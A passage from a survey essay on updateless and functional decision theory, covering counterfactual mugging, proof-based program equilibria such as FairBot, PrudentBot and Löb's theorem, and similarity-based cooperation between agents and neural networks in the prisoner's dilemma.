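Both approaches treat the policy as something that more than one physical system may implement. Without this, choosing a policy in advance would not be enough for cooperation. An agent who chose a policy in advance but counted only its physical effects, as in CDT, would still defect against a twin who was already in the other room and running separately. A comment on *Understanding updatelessness in the context of EDT and CDT* makes the related point that even the version of UDT based on supposing is much closer to an updateless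 EDT than to an updateless CDT.

### Where the starting viewpoint comes from

A UDT agent needs a starting weight for every world that might matter, and the policy she should choose can depend heavily on these weights. In counterfactual mugging, it seems natural to give heads and tails equal weight because the coin is fair. If heads had a starting weight of more than about 99 percent, she should refuse to pay. She does not revise her weights after seeing the coin, so the observation cannot correct a bad choice of weights.

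Examples like this one involve only a few worlds, and whoever writes the example chooses their weights. For the general case, cousin_it suggested a Solomonoff prior, which favours worlds with short descriptions. Dai went further, suggesting that the agent should by default care about every mathematical structure, since she cannot rule out that all of them exist. He acknowledged that nobody knew how to turn what people want into preferences over such structures. This is less of an obstacle to cooperation between exact copies, which share the same weights whatever those are, than to judging whether their shared policy is a good one.

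Logical facts are harder to deal with than coin tosses. Suppose Omega uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, asking the agent for $100 if the digit is even and rewarding her if it is odd. If her prior already includes the fact that the digit is even, she gives no weight to the odd case and refuses to pay. She pays only if she evaluates her policy from a prior that leaves the digit uncertain.

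Such a viewpoint is difficult to construct. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* considers a powerful predictor that has not been told which logical system it is dealing with. It still predicts the digits correctly, because a short program generates them all, while a sequence that matches them for a long time and then changes takes longer to describe. Leaving the axioms of arithmetic out of the starting viewpoint therefore does not keep out their consequences.

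### Acting against what one knows

The agent who pays Omega knows that the coin landed heads and that she will get nothing in return. Schwarz objects that an agent already facing blackmail can no longer choose not to be blackmailed, and the same objection applies here. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026) develops it with an AI that someone blackmails immediately after its creation, before it could commit to anything. The post argues that the advantages of building an AI that refuses to give in do not show why this one should refuse now, without some further claim about what exists. For example, the AI might doubt whether its situation is real, or care about what happens in other realities.

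Several commenters disagreed. One compared refusing to what a poker player does when she rolls dice to decide whether to bluff. If the roll means fold, she folds, even if raising would win more on average in that hand, and nobody thinks this requires unusual views about reality. The reply was that poker players usually play many hands, so a player can benefit causally from having a strategy that others can't exploit. That seems right about most poker games, but it doesn't settle what a player should do in a single hand against an opponent she will never meet again.

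Exact copies in the original twins' dilemma avoid most of this difficulty. They learn nothing that distinguishes one room from the other, so the policy that looked best at the start still looks best when they act, as long as they still treat their choices as linked. The difficulty returns if the copies learn which of them will lose and which will gain.

Dai is unsure whether a person should pay in counterfactual mugging, but he is more confident that people should build AIs that pay. One reason for his doubt is that people care about themselves in a way that UDT does not easily represent. Such values are called indexical because they depend on words such as "I" or "my". A UDT agent can value one copy's money more than another's, but if she favors the twin in room 1, she must still do so when she finds herself in room 2.

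In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai (2023) says that indexical values are not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent who has them would change them if she could. Someone who expects to be copied and then play the twins' dilemma would like both copies to cooperate. She has a reason to change their values or decision theory beforehand if each copy will follow CDT and care only about its own payoff. UDT avoids the problem by assuming that the agent has no indexical values, but Dai points out that humans seem to have them.

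### Too many policies to compare

There are only four possible tables for two inputs and two actions. If the inputs are 20-bit strings and there are still two actions, there are more than a million possible inputs and 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible tables. Dai described his algorithm as a brute-force search only to simplify the explanation, and expected a practical agent to use a cleverer method.

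A practical agent could leave some decisions until later. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* examines a version of UDT that chooses individual actions and often lets a later self decide. This assumes that committing to an action now is no better than leaving the choice to that later self. The assumption fails if an opponent can see present commitments but is not clever enough to anticipate later choices. It also fails if the agent can foresee that its later self will misjudge the consequences.

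Exact copies can still coordinate without finding the best table. If they use the same shortcuts, search in the same order and start from the same information, they will settle on the same table, even if it is a poor one. But the search must not depend on their different inputs. If the copies labelled 1 and 2 examine different tables before running out of time, they may settle on different ones, and the problem Dai corrected in 2010 returns.

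More computing power can also be a disadvantage. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can simulate the predictor and learn the prediction. In a 2023 comment on cousin_it's post, Dai explained how a weaker predictor might reason about a UDT1.1 agent. The agent ignores its observations when it chooses its policy, but it does update on the results of its own calculations. Once it has calculated the prediction, taking both boxes will look better. The predictor therefore expects the agent to take both and leaves the opaque box empty.

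Suppose two players each write down a share of $10 and get nothing if their demands add up to more than $10. A weak player can demand $9, knowing that a stronger player will work this out and settle for $1. The obvious remedy is to choose a policy before doing any calculations, but Dai says nobody knows how to do this without creating other problems.

### Dai's doubts about the theory

Dai wrote in 2023 that he was "really not sure at this point whether UDT is even on the right track." He thought its main achievement might be showing that decision theory was more puzzling than people had realised. He listed seven problems, including indexical values and the choice between conditioning and supposing, and said most were wide open. Another problem on the list is that UDT assumes an agent can inspect her own source code and treat her link to other agents as a well-defined mathematical question.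 Humans cannot do this, so it is unclear how they should decide whose choices are linked to theirs.

One of his puzzles sets the twins' dilemma in a large population where 99 percent of agents follow UDT and 1 percent follow CDT. Random pairs play once, and neither agent can tell which kind the other is. The UDT agents cooperate, because they usually play each other. With the twins' payoffs, a UDT agent gets $990,000 on average and a CDT agent gets $991,000. If the UDT agents all defected instead, everyone would get $1,000.

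The CDT agents therefore do slightly better than the UDT agents whose cooperation they exploit. Dai pointed out that a CDT agent in this population would have good reason to avoid becoming a UDT agent, or handing her decisions to an AI that was one. He found this odd for a theory meant to improve on CDT, though he did not think it proved UDT wrong. He also wondered how people could know they were not in the CDT agent's position.

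A commenter replied that you always have an advantage when others think their choices are linked to yours and you know they are not, just as you have an advantage when you can cheat someone who believes you can't. On this view, the CDT agents profit from being mistaken for UDT agents and would lose this advantage if the UDT agents could identify them. This explains the extra $1,000, but it also means that two UDT agents can rely on each other only if they have some way of knowing that they share a policy.

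## Proving cooperation from known source code

Agents can know from source code that they share a policy. An agent that reads its own program also learns the program of an exact copy, and that of a near-copy if it knows the differences. It can then try to prove what the other agent will do instead of estimating how likely they are to match.

Researchers mostly study this idea in a game where each player is a program that receives the other's source code before it moves. If the players are exact copies, each receives its own source code. This gives them no new information, and their inputs are the same, so they face the twins' dilemma again.

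### Programs that recognise their own text

CliqueBot, the simplest cooperative program for this game, compares the other program's text with its own and cooperates only if the two are identical. J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described such a program in the 1980s, and Moshe Tennenholtz revisited the idea in 2004. Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot unexploitable because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

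Designers also have a reason to use CliqueBot. Suppose two designers each submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma for them, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If both submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. A designer who submits anything else faces a CliqueBot that defects, and so gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching alone, and Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. It is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, even though mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma itself.

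A trivial edit is enough to end this cooperation. If someone adds a comment (a note for human readers that the computer ignores) to one of two CliqueBots, the texts no longer match and both programs defect, although they still work the same way. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard wrote his version in BASIC while McAfee used the language of recursion theory. The two original CliqueBots would therefore have defected against each other. A designer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to think of each one in advance.

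### Why simulation never finishes

An agent could run the other program to see what it does instead of analyzing its source code. Suppose a program simulates its opponent and then does whatever the simulated opponent did. If the opponent is a copy, each simulated program must first simulate its own opponent, so no simulation ever returns an answer.

Programs that decide by simulating each other can loop forever. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes programs that avoid this by occasionally cooperating at random, without simulating anyone. If each program has a one-in-twenty chance of doing so, the chain of simulations stops after an average of twenty programs. The last one cooperates, and all the others copy it. But such a program also cooperates with a defector one time in twenty.

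### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers, so arithmetic can express claims about what a program will do and what can be proved. As long as Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates.

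Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved. This is hard to guess because each program needs a proof about the other before it cooperates, which seems circular, so one might expect both searches to fail. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports putting the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists. All of them either gave the wrong answer at first or gave an invalid argument for the right one.

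The proof relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any arithmetic sentence S, if Peano Arithmetic proves "if S has a proof, then S is true" (written □S → S), then it also proves S.

Löb's theorem is surprising because people who trust Peano Arithmetic believe the conditional "if S has a proof in Peano Arithmetic, then S" for every sentence S. According to the theorem, Peano Arithmetic can prove this conditional only for sentences that it can also prove outright. For example, proving "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1" would amount to proving that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, and by Löb's theorem it would then also prove that 0 = 1. So if Peano Arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

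The conditional is easy to prove for FairBots because a proof that they will cooperate would cause them to cooperate. Suppose one FairBot is written in Python and the other in C++. Let A be the sentence "the Python program cooperates with the C++ program" and B the sentence "the C++ program cooperates with the Python program". Barasz and colleagues then argue as follows.

1. If A has a proof, the C++ program will find it and cooperate, so B is true. Likewise, if B has a proof, A is true.
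2. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can turn it into a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. So if "A and B" has a proof, then A and B are both true.
4. Peano Arithmetic can prove step 3, since the reasoning requires only the text of the two programs and basic facts about proofs.
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic therefore proves "A and B". Each program finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate.

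The argument does not depend on the two texts matching, so one program can contain an extra comment or be written in a different programming language. The programs can even use different systems of axioms, as long as these have enough in common.

Löb's proof avoids the regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, outline how this works for two programs, using the sentence "if this sentence has a proof, the programs will cooperate". Suppose the sentence has a proof. The programs could then verify that the proof exists, combine this fact with the sentence and conclude that they will cooperate, which makes them cooperate. So if the sentence has a proof, the programs cooperate. Since this is what the sentence states, the reasoning is itself a proof of the sentence, and the programs therefore cooperate.

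### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to take the larger payoff. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and no program can exploit it.

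PrudentBot's test involving DefectBot requires stronger axioms than Peano Arithmetic. FairBot defects against DefectBot because Peano Arithmetic cannot prove that DefectBot will cooperate. If Peano Arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that one, and FairBot would cooperate. A proof that FairBot will defect must therefore assume that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, which Peano Arithmetic cannot prove. If PrudentBot used only Peano Arithmetic for both tests, it would not cooperate with itself.

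Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting a program that always cooperates, which some readers may think unfair. In their deliberately silly example, a person with a cold is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, but it won't. Formally, she is in a prisoner's dilemma with a virus that always cooperates, yet nobody thinks she should cooperate in return by infecting her friends.

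Two copies of PrudentBot do no better than two copies of FairBot, so PrudentBot's advantage comes only from playing other programs. Even against other programs, it is not always the best choice. Barasz and colleagues consider a family of programs, including FairBot and PrudentBot, that act only on what they can prove about how others behave. For any two members of the family that behave differently, some other member cooperates with one and defects against the other. A program can therefore always meet an opponent that penalises it for behaviour that helps it against others.

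### A limit on the length of proofs

The FairBot described so far can search forever, which no real computer can do. Critch studied a version that checks every proof of up to k characters and defects if none proves that its opponent cooperates. If k is 10, no such proof fits, so two of these programs defect against each other. Critch wanted to know whether they cooperate when k is large. The original theorem does not settle this because it puts no limit on the length of proofs.

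Critch's bounded theorem concerns a claim that mentions k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". Suppose the axioms prove, for every k, that the claim is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Then the claim holds for every k above some threshold, as long as f(k) grows fast enough. Roughly, f(k) has to grow faster than the logarithm of k, with some allowance for the extra length needed to prove that another proof exists.

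The logarithm appears because the argument for cooperation is almost the same for every k. Only the places that mention k get longer, and even a million takes seven digits to write. FairBot can use proofs of up to k characters, so f(k) is k, which grows much faster than log k. Critch proved that programs with different limits also cooperate if both limits are large enough and each program searches further when its opponent's code is longer.

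Critch and colleagues extended the result to programs that involve chance. Suppose each program cooperates with probability 0.95 if it can prove that the other cooperates with at least that probability, and otherwise defects. When k is large, both cooperate at least 90 percent of the time.

Searching for a proof by checking every string of characters in alphabetical order would take impractically long. Critch and colleagues point out that a designer can put the proof of mutual cooperation first in the search order, so that both programs find it in a fraction of a second. Exact copies would automatically share this search order.

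The published proof of the bounded theorem had a gap. Levine reports that an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found it while checking a list of open problems and suggested a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's assumptions in July 2026.

### Machine-checked proofs

Levine's survey, dated September 2026, also reports that researchers checked this kind of cooperation in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The work it cites, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, covers nine programs, which make 45 pairings, counting each program paired with itself. The researchers proved the outcomes by hand, and an AI system then proved 40 of the 45 again on its own.

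*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) specifies the axioms exactly, proves a bounded version of Löb's theorem for them and confirms that two FairBots cooperate whenever k is large enough. Critch had expected a proof that another proof exists to be proportional in length to the original. Duclaux and colleagues proved a much looser limit, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that it is sufficient. That step took 96,000 of the project's roughly 159,000 lines of code. AI agents wrote most of the code in about two months.

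Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on an open question about how long a proof must be to show that a search for proofs found nothing. If no proof of up to k characters exists, proving this might take more than k characters.

The same question decides whether PrudentBot cooperates with its own copy on a real computer. To show that its copy would defect against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to prove that the copy's search would fail. When both of its tests have the same limit k, the two copies cooperate if a short enough proof of that failure exists and defect otherwise. Nobody knows whether one exists. Barasz and colleagues had expected all their results to carry over to programs with limits, while Critch and colleagues were less sure. FairBot's cooperation with its copy does carry over, but Levine lists how large k must be as an open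 problem.

### Which act needs a proof

FairBot cooperates with itself because it searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates and defects only if it finds none. Its code does not include payoffs, so this result does not depend on mutual cooperation being better than mutual defection.

CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", reverses FairBot's rule by defecting only if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. It never exploits anyone, but two CupodBots defect against each other when k is large. A proof that they will defect would cause them to defect, so by the bounded form of Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Critch and colleagues note that CupodBot does worse against itself than the more guarded FairBot. Being exact copies and knowing each other's code is therefore not enough to make two programs cooperate.

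Critch and colleagues could not prove what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues settled this for their axioms. Under those axioms, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so FairBot's search succeeds exactly when CupodBot's does. Whether both searches succeed or both fail, the two bots act differently. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

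Another program by Critch and colleagues comes closer to Hofstadter's argument from symmetry. It cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates". For exact copies, both halves of this conditional are the same statement, so the proof is trivial and the copies cooperate. The program also cooperates with FairBot, although proving this requires Löb's theorem.

Programs that rely on such conditionals can go badly wrong, because in ordinary logic a conditional is true whenever its first half is false. Critch and colleagues also describe a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects". Duclaux and colleagues proved that, when k is large, this program defects against every program, including CooperateBot, with which Critch and colleagues thought it would cooperate. If it could prove that it will defect, it could also prove the conditional,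 because "I cooperate" would be false, and so it would defect. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that it will defect, whatever its opponent. FDT faces a similar difficulty when an agent already knows what its function returns and has to suppose that it returns something else.

FairBot and PrudentBot have another odd feature. If Peano Arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, and both programs would cooperate with everyone, including DefectBot. In a post of December 3, 2026, transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), in *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search*, tries to avoid this by searching for reasons to cooperate and reasons to defect at the same time. The program goes through proofs one by one and acts on whichever reason it proves first:

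- It cooperates if it proves that there is a proof that the other program cooperates.
- It defects if it proves that a proof of the other program's defection comes earlier in the search than a proof of its own.

If the axioms were inconsistent, the program's action would depend on the order of its proof search, rather than always being cooperation. With consistent axioms, it cooperates with itself, again by Löb's theorem, and defects against DefectBot. Like FairBot, it fails to exploit CooperateBot. The author found the two conditions by brute-force computer search and has no deeper rationale for them. The practical benefit is small, since hardly anyone expects Peano Arithmetic to be inconsistent. The program also has a new weakness, because it runs forever if it proves neither condition.

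### Designing a cooperator and being one

Barasz and colleagues say their results do not yet imply that sufficiently rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They also note that in the 1980s Binmore considered players who exchange descriptions of their programs and still thought it irrational to cooperate.

A causal theorist can accept every theorem about these programs. A designer who submits FairBot causes the opposing program to cooperate, because that program reads FairBot's code before it moves. CDT can recommend submitting FairBot for the same reason that it recommends committing to one-box before the prediction is made in Newcomb's problem. It does not follow that an agent already facing the decision should act like FairBot. Schwarz drew this distinction between building an agent and acting rationally.

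Designers also do not have to choose cooperative programs. Two DefectBots are in program equilibrium too, since neither designer can gain by switching alone. But cooperative programs can do well in competition. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs, in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. All 1,000 random starting populations ended up cooperating fully, and FairBot survived in every one.

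In these simulations, each program knows exactly which program it is facing. Silent copies know each other's code only because they know that they are copies. If someone secretly replaced one of two FairBots with DefectBot, the other would still treat its opponent as a FairBot, so it would cooperate and get nothing. Duclaux and colleagues prove a more general result. If each player can always switch to a program that behaves differently but looks the same to the opponent, program equilibria in which nobody randomises have the same outcomes as in the ordinary game, which for the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Proof-based cooperation between silent copies therefore depends on a guarantee that nobody has tampered with either copy.

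Critch argues that the results should still trouble causal theorists. Suppose two FairBots run on separate computers in separate rooms and display their answers at the same moment. Neither display affects the other, so by causal reasoning either program would do better to display "defect". Critch replies that this is incoherent, because no program can defect while a FairBot that knows its code cooperates with it. That is true, but causal theorists already accept that one exact copy cannot defect while the other cooperates, and they still recommend defecting. The theorems make the link between the two programs precise, but they do not settle whether a rational agent should take it into account.

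The approach also requires exact knowledge of code, which LaVictoire and colleagues acknowledge even artificial agents would rarely have. Critch and colleagues note that even with the code, a program like FairBot will not cooperate with an opponent whose code is too tangled to analyse, however cooperative that opponent is. Large neural networks are an extreme case, since their behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Exact copies of a deterministic network will give the same answer, but it is hard to prove that this answer will be "cooperate", or that a slightly retrained copy will give it too. Duclaux and colleagues say that much work remains to connect their toy programs to such networks.

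FairBot also defects when it has strong evidence, but no proof, that its opponent will cooperate, even if the opponent is 99 percent likely to do so. Other researchers have therefore studied agents that cooperate based on a rough measure of how different two programs are.

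## Whether cooperation survives small differences in code

Two programs can differ by a few lines of code and still make the same choice almost every time. An EDT agent can still cooperate despite such differences, because what matters to it is only how strongly its choice is evidence of the other agent's. Cooperation seems harder to justify under FDT, because two slightly different programs may not compute the same function.

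### The near-copy objection to FDT

A LessWrong post, *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, argues that two FDT agents would defect against each other in any version of the dilemma they were likely to meet. No real agent can follow FDT or UDT perfectly. One agent might estimate expected payoffs from a random sample of possible outcomes, while another might use rules of thumb for plans that are too complicated to evaluate. Both try to follow the ideal theory, but they compute different functions because they approximate it differently.

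In an FDT graph, exact copies share one node, with an arrow to each of their acts. Near-copies have separate nodes, one for each approximation, below a node for the ideal theory. When an agent supposes that her own approximation returns "cooperate", the other agent's node doesn't change, because no arrow runs to it from hers. She therefore treats the other agent's act as fixed and defects, as a CDT agent would.

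The post describes a CDT agent who counts a perfect physical copy as herself. She could cooperate with the copy, because it does whatever she does. But if their rooms were different colours, the copy would no longer be perfect, and she would go back to defecting. According to the post, FDT agents are in much the same position, because two real programs will hardly ever approximate FDT in exactly the same way.

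An evidential agent can still cooperate. Suppose that each agent independently follows the ideal theory 90 percent of the time, and that each thinks the theory is equally likely to recommend either act. The chance that they match is then 0.82, as it was for the players who shared an inclination. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, that is enough for EDT agents to cooperate, and they would do so whenever each followed the theory more than about 85 percent of the time. The author therefore prefers a version of UDT in which the agent conditions on her output instead of supposing it.

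As the author acknowledges, this argument for cooperation works only if nothing screens off the evidence that one agent's choice provides about the other's. Like a player who discovers the shared inclination, an agent who works out what the ideal theory recommends learns nothing more about the other agent from her own choice, so under EDT she should defect. The problem could be worse here, because the agents who best approximate the theory are also the most likely to work out what it recommends.

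The correlation may also be weaker than the example assumes. The author considers two developers who each give an AI a few basic principles and let it improve its own reasoning. Small differences between the principles could grow until the two AIs are too weakly correlated to cooperate, even if both reason evidentially. An agent with little computing power might also overlook the correlation and defect.

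### When a close approximation is enough

Levinstein and Soares take the opposite view in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Their FDT agent cooperates because her twin is running "(a close approximation of) my algorithm". The post's author objects that they never explain why a close approximation would be enough. Levinstein and Soares concede that a full statement of FDT needs an account of similarity between algorithms, but leave it to future work.

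One possible explanation is that the agent can't rule out that both programs compute the same function. The post argues that this is too unlikely to matter, since there are countless ways to approximate a theory. But how likely it has to be depends on the payoffs. In the twins' dilemma, cooperating costs an agent $1,000 and, if the functions are the same, brings her $1,000,000 from the other twin. She should cooperate if the chance that they are the same is greater than one in a thousand. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, she gives up 1 by cooperating and gains 2 from the other agent if the functions are the same. The chance must then be greater than one half, which makes the objection much stronger.

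Another reply is that agents can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without sharing all of their code. *Notes on Can you control the past* argues that they need to share only a decision algorithm, which is "notably smaller than your entire mind." Only a copy of someone's entire mind would draw the same silly picture at the same moment, but many other minds would make the same choice in a simple decision problem.

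The post considers a similar idea, that two agents might follow the ideal theory exactly in easy problems, including the prisoner's dilemma, and approximate it only in hard ones. It objects that both agents would have to draw the line between easy and hard problems in exactly the same place, because it treats a function as a complete table of what to do in every situation, and two tables that differ in a single entry are different functions.

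Requiring all of two programs' code to match seems too strict. Two programs may play chess differently and still use the same routine to compare payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. Updating the chess code in one of them is no reason to treat the payoff routine as two separate functions. A commenter on the post noted that people add nodes for such functions to a model because they help to predict what follows from a decision. Agents with different concerns may therefore draw different graphs, and nobody has to derive the nodes from the history of the software. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* also takes a practical approach and deliberately leaves open when two algorithms are the same. This may be enough for a programmer who knows which routines two programs share, but it doesn't settle borderline cases.

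One agent's choice can also depend on another's without the reverse being true. Suppose someone builds a second program by recording what the first one recommends and adding a little noise. The first program's output then affects what the second does, so under FDT the first has a reason to cooperate.

The shared-routine reply works well if the programs differ only in how reliably they carry out the routine's answer. They are then like the twins who sometimes slip, and FDT recommends cooperating.

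The reply is less convincing if each program keeps reasoning in its own way after the shared routine finishes. One agent can then ask whether to act on the routine's answer, given that the other has received the same one. If the answer is "cooperate" and the other agent will act on it regardless, the first agent gains 1 by defecting. The post describes a similar failure in agents who try to cooperate by imagining that they are choosing the output of the ideal theory. Each expects the other to cooperate for this reason and tries to exploit it, so both defect. The agents therefore have to share the last piece of reasoning that could change either one's mind.

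### Agents that can see how different they are

None of these replies gives an agent a way to measure how similar another agent is to it. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study agents that receive such a measure. In their setup, two people each submit a policy to play a game for them. Before acting, each policy sees one number that indicates how differently the two policies make this decision. A trusted mediator might provide the number, or the agents might have rougher evidence, such as knowing that they came from the same code base.

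This requires much less information than FairBot, which has to read the other program's code. It also suits neural networks better. A network that had to read an opponent of its own size would need an input at least as large as itself, but successful networks are usually far larger than their inputs.

In the simplest version, each player gets G if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets G + 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by G. If G is 2, the payoffs are the familiar 3, 2, 1 and 0.

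Each person chooses a threshold, and her policy cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two people's thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. For example, if the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.75, the gap is 0.25. The policy with the lower threshold then cooperates if its error is at most 0.25, which happens 25 percent of the time, and the other cooperates if its error is at most 0.5, which happens 50 percent of the time.

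If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. Suppose one person lowers hers to 0.9. Her policy now defects 20 percent of the time, because its threshold is lower and the gap is wider. The wider gap also makes the other policy defect 10 percent of the time. She gains 0.2 from her policy's defections and loses 0.1 × G from the other policy's. If G is 3, she loses 0.3, which is more than she gains, so she would have done better to keep her threshold at 1. If G is 2, she breaks even.

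Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when G is at least 2, any shared threshold above 0 and up to 1 is a Nash equilibrium. Thresholds of 0 or below are also equilibria, in which both policies always defect.

Cooperation depends more on the shape of the noise than on its size. If the errors become ten times as large, the players can multiply their thresholds by ten and cooperate as often as before. But if there is no limit to how large an error can be, a policy always cooperates with its copy only if it ignores the number, and the best response to that policy is to defect. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and errors that follow a bell curve, the highest threshold in equilibrium is at the peak of the curve. Half of all errors are larger than this, so the policies cooperate at most half the time.

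Deception is a more serious problem, and Oesterheld and colleagues also consider players who can sometimes fake a difference of zero. Suppose a policy that always defects passes for a copy with probability f, and its opponent cooperates only with players that appear to be copies. The defector's expected payoff is fG + 1, while a real copy would get G. Faking therefore gives a higher expected payoff if f is greater than 1 − 1/G, which is 50 percent when G is 2 and 90 percent when G is 10.

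### What the number makes possible

With a suitable measure of difference, the players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them at least what she could guarantee herself. In this prisoner's dilemma, each can guarantee herself 1 by defecting. In principle, then, a single number measuring their difference lets players sustain the same range of outcomes as programs that read each other's full source code.

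However, the measure in the proof has little to do with similarity. It is 0 for one chosen pair of policies and 1 for any other pair. The players could use it to sustain an outcome in which one always cooperates and the other cooperates only two-thirds of the time, even though their policies are different.

Oesterheld and colleagues get a fairer result by requiring the measure to treat the players alike and be lowest for copies. They also require that a player be able to act however she likes while appearing as different as possible from her opponent. The result covers symmetric games in which each player's act adds a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other player does. In these games, an equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if no other equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for the other. The proof uses the idea that a player who was getting less could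 often do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players must therefore cooperate equally often in the best equilibrium, but the theorem does not establish how often.

Oesterheld and colleagues trained neural networks on a harder version of the dilemma to see whether agents could learn to cooperate in this way. Cooperating and defecting were each a complicated function from ten numbers to three, and a network could do something in between. Full mutual cooperation gave each network a payoff of −1, and full mutual defection gave each −5. Each network received the average distance between the two networks' outputs, plus noise. The networks were then trained in turn, each to increase its own payoff against the other.

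When the networks started from random settings, they generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −5.26 over 26 runs. Cooperating only with similar opponents helps a network only if its opponent has the same kind of policy. Neither network had such a policy at the start, so neither gained by learning one.

In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network separately to do well against its own copy and against random networks. This taught the networks to cooperate when the difference was small and defect when it was large. When the networks later trained in pairs, 26 of the 28 pairs settled on partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77. The networks had cooperated almost fully before this paired training, so the pressure to exploit a partner undid some of what they had learned. Oesterheld and colleagues also warn that a network that can tell its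 copy from a random network may not recognise an opponent trained to exploit it.

A causal theorist can accept these results, because a person who changes her policy causes a change in the number that both policies receive. But a CDT agent who is already in the game and sees a difference of zero would still defect, since her act can no longer affect what the other agent has seen.

### When the other agent might change course too

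In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) make similarity part of the agent's own reasoning, to capture the way many language models reason when told that another agent is similar to them. Suppose that all the players intend to follow the same strategy and one of them considers switching to another. She assumes that each of the others will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise stay with the original strategy. If no player expects to gain by switching under this assumption, the original strategy is a b-similarity equilibrium.

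If b is 0, nobody else would switch, and the definition is that of a Nash equilibrium in which everyone has the same strategy. If b is 1, as with exact copies of a deterministic program, everyone switches together, so the only equilibria are the strategies that are best when everyone follows them.

Suppose both players intend to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and b is the probability that one player switches given that the other does. A player who switches to defecting gets 1 if the other switches too and 3 if the other still cooperates, so she expects 3 − 2b. This is less than the 2 she gets by cooperating if b is above 0.5. If both players instead intend to defect, a player who switches to cooperating gets 2 if the other switches too and 0 otherwise, so she expects 2b. This is more than the 1 she gets by defecting if b is above 0.5. The only equilibrium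 is therefore mutual cooperation when b is above 0.5 and mutual defection when b is below 0.5.

The earlier threshold for these payoffs was a 0.75 chance that the players match. The figures differ because an agent who doesn't switch may still match. If both players intend to cooperate and b is 0.5, a player is certain to match the other by cooperating and has a 0.5 chance of matching by defecting, which averages to 0.75. If both intend to defect, the same two chances apply with the acts reversed.

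A player deciding whether to cooperate needs to know how much likelier the other player is to cooperate if she cooperates than if she defects. Cooperating lowers her payoff by 1, and the other player's cooperation raises it by 2, so cooperating gives her the higher expected payoff when this difference in probability is more than 0.5. In the model of Kundu and colleagues, the difference is b. If instead the other player's act matches hers with probability p, whichever act she chooses, the other player cooperates with probability p when she cooperates and 1 − p when she defects. The difference is then 2p − 1, which is more than 0.5 when p is above 0.75.

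The two thresholds are related in the same way for other payoffs, as long as cooperating costs the same whatever the other player does.

| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | b must be above | Chance of matching must be above |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 6, 5, 1, 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 11, 10, 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Twins: 1,001,000, 1,000,000, 1,000, 0 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |

Telling an agent that another is "60 percent similar" to it is therefore not very helpful. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, an evidential agent should cooperate if the figure means that b is 0.6, but defect if it means that the two agents have a 60 percent chance of making the same choice.

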